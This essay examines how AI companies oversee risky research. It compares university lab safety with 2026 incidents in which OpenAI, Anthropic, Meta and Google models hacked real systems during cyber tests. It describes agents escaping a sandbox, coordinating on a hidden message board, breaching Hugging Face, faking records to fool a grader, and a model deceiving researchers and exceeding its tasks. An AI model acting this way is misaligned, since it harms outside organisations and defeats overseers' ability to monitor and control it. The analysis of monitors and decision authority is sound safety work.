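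Many machine learning researchers supported review in principle. In autumn 2019, a few months before NeurIPS announced its requirement, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Their *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that roughly 60% thought research institutions should review work for potential harm before publishing it, and 68% wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. Only about one in six of those invited took part, and people interested in ethics were probably more likely to reply. Agreeing that institutions should review research is also much easier than accepting a reviewer's decision to block one's own.

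Stanford's Ethics and Society Review withheld grant money until researchers had completed an ethics review. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university had to describe the risks their project posed to society and say how they would reduce them, and a panel of academics from several disciplines could ask for changes. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the programme's first year of reviews in *Ethics and society review* (2021). All 26 researchers who responded to their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 15 of them, or 58%, said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%.

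Researchers who may want another grant have a reason to speak well of the process, and a change of design isn't necessarily an improvement. But the timing was far better than at NeurIPS, because the researchers could still change their plans. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the range of people consulted, misuse and the make-up of datasets. It wasn't set up to check whether a model could escape from its test environment, which would require a reviewer to see the code and the network settings. A company could still copy the basic arrangement by withholding computing power, rather than a grant, until a reviewer is satisfied.

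A lab that had researchers review each other's experiments would need to choose the reviewers carefully. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals may pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a good machine learning researcher may not know what to look for when reviewing a colleague's experiment.

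### What carries over to an AI company

An AI company is better placed than a university to enforce safety rules. It owns the computers, so it can record what researchers do on them and withdraw their access within minutes, whereas Eastern's central safety staff inspected each laboratory twice a year. Its researchers don't bring their own grants, and it can dismiss them. If university safety rules fail mainly because principal investigators control the money, safety rules should work much better in companies.

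Better detection solves only part of the problem. Inspectors at UCLA and Texas Tech had found violations but lacked the authority to get them fixed. An AI company would repeat Texas Tech's mistake if its safety team could see every experiment but had to persuade a senior researcher to stop one.

Basbug and colleagues caution that industrial research firms may not behave like the university they studied. But Huising and Silbey argue that most organisations contain some people who are hard to govern, because of their rank or because the organisation depends on them. Leading AI researchers fit this description, though their power comes from being scarce and able to leave, while a professor's comes partly from grants. The threat of dismissal has little effect on them because a competitor would hire them within days.

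Junior researchers at AI labs, like graduate students, may depend on the people they would have to report. Managers at OpenAI hand out some of the computing power, so a junior researcher who reports a manager's experiment could offend the person who supplies it. Junior AI researchers can probably find another job more easily than a student can find another supervisor, which should make them somewhat more willing to report.

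Company executives have more power than university administrators to stop an experiment, but they also have a stronger reason to let it continue. A vice president at Texas Tech had little to gain from any particular batch of explosives, while the head of an AI company may badly want the results of a training run.

AI research also puts different people at risk than chemistry does. Chemists who ignore safety rules may lose their own fingers. Basbug and colleagues describe earlier research by Evans and Silbey, who found that scientists followed safety rules without exception when an activity endangered people, the environment, the experiment and relations with colleagues all at once. When only some of these were at stake, compliance varied from case to case. An AI model that breaks into another company's systems may not harm the researcher or the experiment, so self-interest is a weaker safeguard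 than in chemistry.

Safety rules can fail even when researchers follow them. Karen Wetterhahn, a chemist at Dartmouth College, was following the standard precautions in 1996 when she spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury on her latex glove. She died ten months later, and tests showed that the compound passes through latex almost immediately. Researchers testing a new AI model can be in a similar position, because they may not know which safeguards it can bypass until it has bypassed them.

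If autonomy weakens oversight at a company in the way the university studies suggest, exemptions and unresolved alerts should be most common in the work of the researchers the company most needs to keep. A company could check this in its own records.

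## Research systems that ran under weaker controls than products

Most of an AI company's safeguards stand between a model and its customers. Before release, researchers need to change a model quickly, give it new tools and sometimes switch off the filters that keep customers from misusing it. Looser controls during research look reasonable because the model will be checked properly before release, but a model that can break into computers can do harm while still in the lab, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

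### Why the test ran without safeguards

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit a weakness in software. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. For the test, OpenAI switched off safeguards including its classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic describes running without such safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

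That left the sandbox as the main protection for the outside world. It had no direct internet connection, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. Many research jobs shared one login to the service by design, and network rules were stricter for some jobs than for others. In its technical report, OpenAI says the rules balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

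An internal research model caused most of the damage. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it and OpenAI never intended to release it, so it would never have reached the release gate.

### What the agents did

The trouble began during training in May, when some agents that couldn't complete their tasks, often because a file was out of reach, tried to get what they needed through the package service. They also began leaving notes there for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents were sometimes rewarded during training for probing and exploiting their surroundings, which may have taught the model to do it more.

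In July, agents taking ExploitGym set up a new message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of Sol.

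The attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the automatic grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to disqualify a flag obtained by cheating, and they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the grader worked.

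Many agents were also attempting impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the motive for cheating.

### Four missed signals

In late May, the internal team that saw an agent using the message board also noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, how the team interpreted the activity, or whether it told anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that staff decided not to interfere or tell their superiors. That may be true, but OpenAI has published only that the team saw the activity and that the leaders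 who handled a related incident in July were unaware of the message board.

Researcher autonomy is part of the explanation if the team was running the experiment and therefore judging its own work, but it probably had little to do with it if this was a security team. The team may also have mistaken what it saw for another routine fault, which is an easy mistake for researchers who deal with such behavior all the time. Models often find ways to cheat in training, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen.

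On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before, but responders didn't discover this until July.

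Poor communication can't fully explain that decision, because the responders already knew about the message board. They may have found it easy to dismiss an alert about hacking during a hacking test. They may also have deferred to researchers who wanted the results, which would make the researchers' autonomy a cause. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons or say who could have overruled them. It has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, which suggests this wasn't clear enough in June.

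The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login from new jobs and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

This time OpenAI does give a cause, poor communication. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so they repaired the server without dealing with what the model had learned. The model had trained while the old board was running, and its agents soon built another. The researchers who trained it might have anticipated this if they and the security team had shared what they knew.

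Security engineering was also weak, because OpenAI had made the safety of the sandbox depend on a single piece of software having no undiscovered flaws. It would be unfair to expect engineers to have fixed the specific flaws the agents used, since nobody had known about them. OpenAI may also have been hasty, since it resumed testing only two days after the takeover. It doesn't say who wanted the tests back so soon, and the internal research model had no launch date to meet.

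The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, after agents had attacked its internal systems and set off an alert the day before.

Even after that alert, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI recognized the problem late mostly because it wasn't monitoring these tests with the tools it had for reading the agents' reasoning.

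In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS treats the whole incident as a failure of response. That fits the evidence from 27 June and 5 July well. OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about how much it should have done. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in its blog post of the same day.

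Nothing OpenAI has published describes a researcher resisting a reviewer or demanding an exemption. Researchers' autonomy may still have mattered. To find out, an investigator would need to know who was responsible for the tests and whether the on-call staff felt free to stop them.

### Would product safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI found that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity. That finding covers several safeguards, and it means much more for some than for others.

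The classifiers would have flagged the agents' work, but also the hacking that OpenAI wanted to measure, so keeping them on would have prevented the escape largely because the test could not have run.

OpenAI's products also give agents standing instructions to stay within bounds. In a test the company built after the incident, running models with a product's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Another safeguard, auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. Researchers could probably use both safeguards in a hacking test, although a model with cautious instructions may not show everything it can do.

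The need for accurate results is a good reason to switch off filters, but not to leave agents unmonitored, because reading an agent's reasoning needn't change how it performs. OpenAI's monitoring didn't yet cover these evaluations, but the company believes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The estimate of a day's warning is probably generous. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight about this incident, so it isn't surprising that they do well on it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert and had correctly traced its source, but the test carried on.

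### What the investigators couldn't examine

METR's report is the only independent account of the incident, and it isn't enough to determine why people failed to respond. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May sightings and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation were.

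They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mostly about the agents' behaviour and the data. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one employee whose job included talking to METR was later fired over how he did it, though OpenAI denies that the dismissals concerned safety.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents running Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found several errors in the agents' analysis and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries faked by agents, although the examples METR found were small and obvious tests.

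OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Although it stands by its findings, METR admits, unusually and to its credit, that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. This suggests that an evaluator who depends on an invitation can't be completely independent.

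METR and Redwood couldn't run the internal research model either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Jackson and Ford acknowledge that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits, but object that the company responsible for the incident set them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of root causes could take weeks or months. Interviewing the people on call and reading their messages might be enough to answer the narrower question of why staff let the tests continue in June.

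### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Several developers with different habits from OpenAI's had similar incidents, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's culture caused the incident there.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest had happened in April, about three months before anyone at the company noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

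Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out to get online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

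The three models behaved differently, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. The third, an unreleased internal research prototype, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which suggests that unreleased models aren't necessarily the most reckless.

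Two of the three affected organisations didn't know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's own search also missed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. A developer can therefore have a full record of a break-in by its own model for months without knowing the break-in happened.

Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The same objection applies here as to OpenAI's claim about classifiers, because filters that block hacking would also have blocked the test. Checking that the environment was really offline would not have reduced the test's scientific value.

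Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. The Indian Express reported a similar case at Google in September 2026 under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates this incident from the other cases because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The model again ran without its cyber safeguards and took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute had no product to launch and no star researchers whom a rival lab might recruit by offering more computing power.

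In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, testers turned off the filters and relied on a network boundary that failed. That looks more like a common testing practice than a consequence of letting researchers choose their projects. But the comparison is limited because frontier developers hire from the same universities and from one another, so they may share an academic attitude to testing, and none of them can serve as a control group. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company has looked for them.

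Commercial pressure doesn't explain the pattern well either. The model that did most of the damage at OpenAI wasn't intended for release, and one of Anthropic's three models wasn't either. Competition may still explain why companies were testing such capable models before they had secured their test environments.

### What OpenAI's researchers gave up

OpenAI's changes mostly restrict how its researchers work. On 20 July the company cut off outbound network access for its research sandboxes, and it later removed the package service from them. High-risk experiments may no longer have any route to the internet. Other research jobs need case-by-case approval from OpenAI to use live web pages. A researcher who used to let an agent download whatever it needed may now have to wait for approval.

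OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever an Astra-class model uses tools for any purpose. People other than those running an experiment can stop it, and OpenAI is building software that could halt all evaluations of a particular type across the company. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut experiments down automatically.

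Setting the rules by capability leaves researchers freer to experiment with weaker models, which seems a sensible compromise. It requires OpenAI to estimate a new model's capability before it finishes testing the model, and to know where its models are running. The company reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the incident, but six days later it had to shut down another version it found still in use.

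OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a safe choice, but it makes it harder to study why the model behaved as it did. Safety researchers have to work from old transcripts, though they might have learned more by running new experiments on the model in a secure environment.

In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) accepted that strict controls would come "at the cost of research velocity". By late August it reported significant cost and delays to frontier research, including a pause in some training. It hasn't published how many experiments it delayed or cancelled, so outsiders can't tell how much the controls have disrupted its research.

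Most of the new rules limit what Zalewska-Kurek and Harms call operational autonomy. Researchers can still study the same questions, but in a more closely guarded environment. However, OpenAI also moved some staff onto security, safety and alignment work, and that affected which problems they could work on.

### Which laws apply before release

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models and systems that companies sell or put to use. Besides exempting purely scientific work, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This second exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A model's accidental escape from a simulation probably doesn't fit that definition.

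The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from development. But its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A company's duties for a model it sells may therefore cover that model's development, but they probably don't cover a prototype it never plans to sell, like the one at OpenAI.

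California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law has no general exemption for research, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

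SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but it isn't obvious that the Hugging Face attack was one. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to produce it. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, and METR found agents tampering with their own records to fool the grader. A lawyer could argue either way about whether fooling an automatic grader amounts to deceiving the developer.

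Older laws apply whether or not a company has released its model, but they were written for human offenders. The main federal anti-hacking statute in the United States punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has nevertheless subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents. Those documents could reveal more about what happened on 27 June than METR was able to learn. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would have required OpenAI to get outside approval before it restarted the tests on 7 July.

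## Who can stop a project or a launch

When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that a hacking test could continue, it wasn't clear who could have overruled them. Frontier developers have written rules about when to stop work, but the person who applies them may report to the executive who wants the results. A company can put its safety staff inside the research organisation and treat them as colleagues, or set up a separate body with its own reporting line and the power to refuse.

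### Colleagues or inspectors

Embedded safety staff learn most of what they know from daily work, such as attending research meetings and trying out half-trained models. They often hear about a large training run before it has a start date. They can advise against the run, but the head of research decides whether it goes ahead. The chief executive or the board could reverse that decision, though neither is likely to hear about a disagreement that the research organisation has already settled.

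Safety staff who first get a model a week before launch can test it, but they need to see it earlier to change it. OpenAI now applies its core alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models, for example by training them to be honest about what they have done.

Researchers also listen more readily to people who understand their work, much as scientists at Eastern respected safety staff who did useful chores. After OpenAI dissolved a separate safety team in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping its researchers separate might have been a problem, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic.

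Reviewers embedded in a research group aren't independent, because refusing a project means opposing a boss who influences their pay, promotion and computing power. When they fail, they tend to do so quietly, by toning down the objection or accepting a promise to fix the problem later, and nobody outside the group finds out.

A separate body relies on documents that researchers submit or tests that its own staff run. Its head decides whether to stop a project or launch, and only the chief executive or the board can reverse that decision, so they have to take responsibility for doing so. This works badly if researchers don't want to tell the body anything. Some scientists at Texas Tech thought inspectors were building a case against them, and people who feel that way rarely volunteer information. The body may also never hear about a small exploratory experiment.

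People can also bypass a safety board. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it. Even full formal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave.

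A company could combine the two designs by having embedded staff gather the evidence and someone outside research decide whether it is good enough. The embedded staff would need to be able to take a disagreement to that person without asking their manager first.

### OpenAI moves safety into research

OpenAI has moved towards embedding safety researchers in other teams since 2024. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI almost immediately dissolved the team and moved its researchers into the wider research organisation. Lawfare quotes Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

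OpenAI's Superalignment team did research and didn't approve launches, so closing it didn't remove a check on releases. By Leike's account, the team struggled to get computing power even though it had its own leaders and a public promise of resources. A separate safety body could have the same trouble if it depends on the research division for computing power.

More safety staff left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team, and the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage didn't think OpenAI was ready for the technology it was trying to build, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

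Altman later gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relies on a report in The Information, says that safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. Research and security therefore had different heads, which may have contributed to the difficulties in July, when the people repairing the package service didn't know what the model had learned in training.

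That month Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Glaese reports to Chen, who also ranks OpenAI's research projects and allocates its chips. He is therefore responsible for both the people who want a training run and those who might object to it.

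The merger came after staff let the hacking test continue in June, so it can't explain why they did. WIRED reported the merger on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but added that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the team still existed. The spokesperson also said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

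All sides agree that different senior staff now look after different risks, but they disagree about whether those staff still make up a team. This matters because risks can combine. A model might be fairly good at hacking and fairly good at planning laboratory work, and each specialist might find the result in their own area acceptable. Somebody has to weigh the two results together, and OpenAI says that person is Jain.

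### Decision routes at three companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. A board committee can demand information and review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members. In September 2024 the company made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair, and said the committee could delay a release. OpenAI therefore has embedded safety staff and, at least formally, an independent body above them. The committee still gets much of its information from executives, and OpenAI's announcement of its August 2026 training pause doesn't mention the committee.

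Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could proceed. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a former physics professor, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan is well qualified to judge the evidence, but he also helps lead the research he has to judge.

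In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and turned to regular public risk reports. That August, Heath (2026) asked in *Will Anthropic slow down?* what would make the company slow down as OpenAI had. Under the revised policy, that decision depends more on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous ability, and corporate councils review and approve the plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads one of these councils, the AGI Safety Council. The lab's chief operating officer has co-chaired another, the Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

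One research leader would find it harder to dominate a council than to dominate a single safety officer. But Google names its councils only as examples of the bodies that might approve a plan, so outsiders can't easily tell which body makes the final decision if they disagree. At all three companies, employees supply most of the evidence, and executives or their appointees make the first decision about it.

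### When the launch date came first

The best-known case of rushed testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and one said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that researchers had been asked for more thorough tests than planned but had only nine days for them, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference. OpenAI maintained that it hadn't cut corners, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful.

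In this case, managers set the date and the staff doing the tests wanted more time, so researcher autonomy can't have been the cause. A bit more autonomy might have helped.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers sometimes had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Heidecke, then head of safety systems, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation can run known tests faster, but it's less obvious that it can replace two months of people probing a model for abilities nobody had thought to test for.

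Later that month OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. According to the company's account, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because automated tests and a trial with users looked good, and afterwards called this the wrong decision. It also promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

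The flattery case fits the start-up habit of fixing faults after they appear. Unlike the break-ins of 2026, it happened in a product. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since the company gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' unease.

### Who stopped work in 2026

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's August 2026 pause was the first time the company had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. Altman announced it and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained it to reporters. OpenAI's announcement uses "we" throughout when describing the decisions and doesn't name a person. Since the Preparedness Framework leaves final decisions to the chief executive or his delegate, Altman probably made or approved this one.

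It's also unclear how much choice Altman had. Forlini notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached its "Critical" threshold, and on 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. According to The Deep View, Altman gave TIME a broader reason, that the company's most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected.

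If the rule forced the pause, it might also restrain a future chief executive who wanted to continue, but if Altman chose to pause, the next pause depends on him making that choice again. The details suggest he had a good deal of choice, because the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks while some Astra training and evaluations continued under stricter security.

The pause came at a commercially awkward time for OpenAI. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, that its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. Altman said new models would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later releases. Some online commentators suspected a publicity exercise, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't rule out either explanation,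 but OpenAI did accept delays to research while its investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic.

A listed company might find this harder. Heath thinks the same announcement could have caused a strong stock market reaction, and Anthropic was then preparing to go public.

OpenAI paused training in September after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

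At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. During internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026). The cancellation interrupted a very fast release schedule, as OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the previous week. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

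Jain said publicly that OpenAI cancelled the model because it fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). She is the person most likely to have recommended the cancellation, though the framework gave Altman or his delegate the final decision.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of embedding. Safety staff who reported to research leaders found a serious problem, and the company gave up a launch because of it. But a model that ignores instructions and meddles with things outside its task is also a poor product, so the people responsible for sales had their own reason to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and the head of research wanted to launch the next day, but that the safety staff thought dangerous. None of the 2026 halts is known to have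 been like that.

Some smaller decisions stay with the person doing the work. After OpenAI withdrew staff access to its long-running model earlier in 2026, it built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the user can then resume the session if the alert was false. This is convenient, and most alerts may well be false, but the researcher who wants the result also judges the alert. The rules OpenAI announced in August for the most serious alerts are much better in this respect, because other teams also judge the alert and doubt is treated as a reason to stop.

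### Robinson's case for nuclear safeguards

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's main launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central claim that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and his warning that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

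A safety staffer who quit OpenAI proposed running AI companies more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

The claim about periodic failures is close to true by definition, since under iterative deployment each repair follows a failure. OpenAI can, however, dispute how much harm the first failure must cause. The company gave only a few people access to the long-running model, withdrew it when something went wrong, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

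That works as long as the first failure stays small. The first failure at Hugging Face did not stay small, even though the models were in a test environment. Improvement may also be too slow. If a company has half as many failures but each does three times the harm, total harm still rises by half.

Redundancy can reduce failures much faster, provided that the layers are independent. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous experiment 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time:

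0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that there is also a 5% chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as a research chief who insists on going ahead or a model that has learned to fool every monitor. The chance of a miss becomes:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

That's about 5%, or fifty times worse, even though the company still has three checks. These numbers are invented, but nuclear engineers worry about common causes of failure for the same reason. Three safety reviewers who report to the same executive provide less protection than three independent reviewers would.

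OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Some of this is the redundancy Robinson wants. For example, the company says it has redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one system isn't enough to reach the internet. But the reply is mostly about technology, and Robinson also complained about how the company makes decisions as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

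The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers know a good deal about how pumps and valves fail, and can estimate how often. AI companies have no comparable knowledge of how their models fail, and a model, unlike a valve, can look for ways around a safeguard. Nuclear operators also learned some of their caution from failure. The American industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. People from other industries know how to add redundancy once they understand the hazard, but they can't tell an AI company what its next model will do.

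Robinson's published complaints are about launches and trial and error, not about researchers having too much freedom. But he saw the company through its launches, so he may have known less about the early experiments, where researchers have the most autonomy.

### Would such rules suit exploratory work?

Slow planning is easier to justify for a launch, which happens a few times a year, than for small experiments. In the hypothetical lab with 200 researchers and AI agents, reviewers would have to check 2,000 experiments a month. Spending an hour on each would take 12 or 13 full-time reviewers, and an hour isn't long enough to understand a complicated experiment. Researchers would have to wait for approval, and many would look for ways to avoid asking for it.

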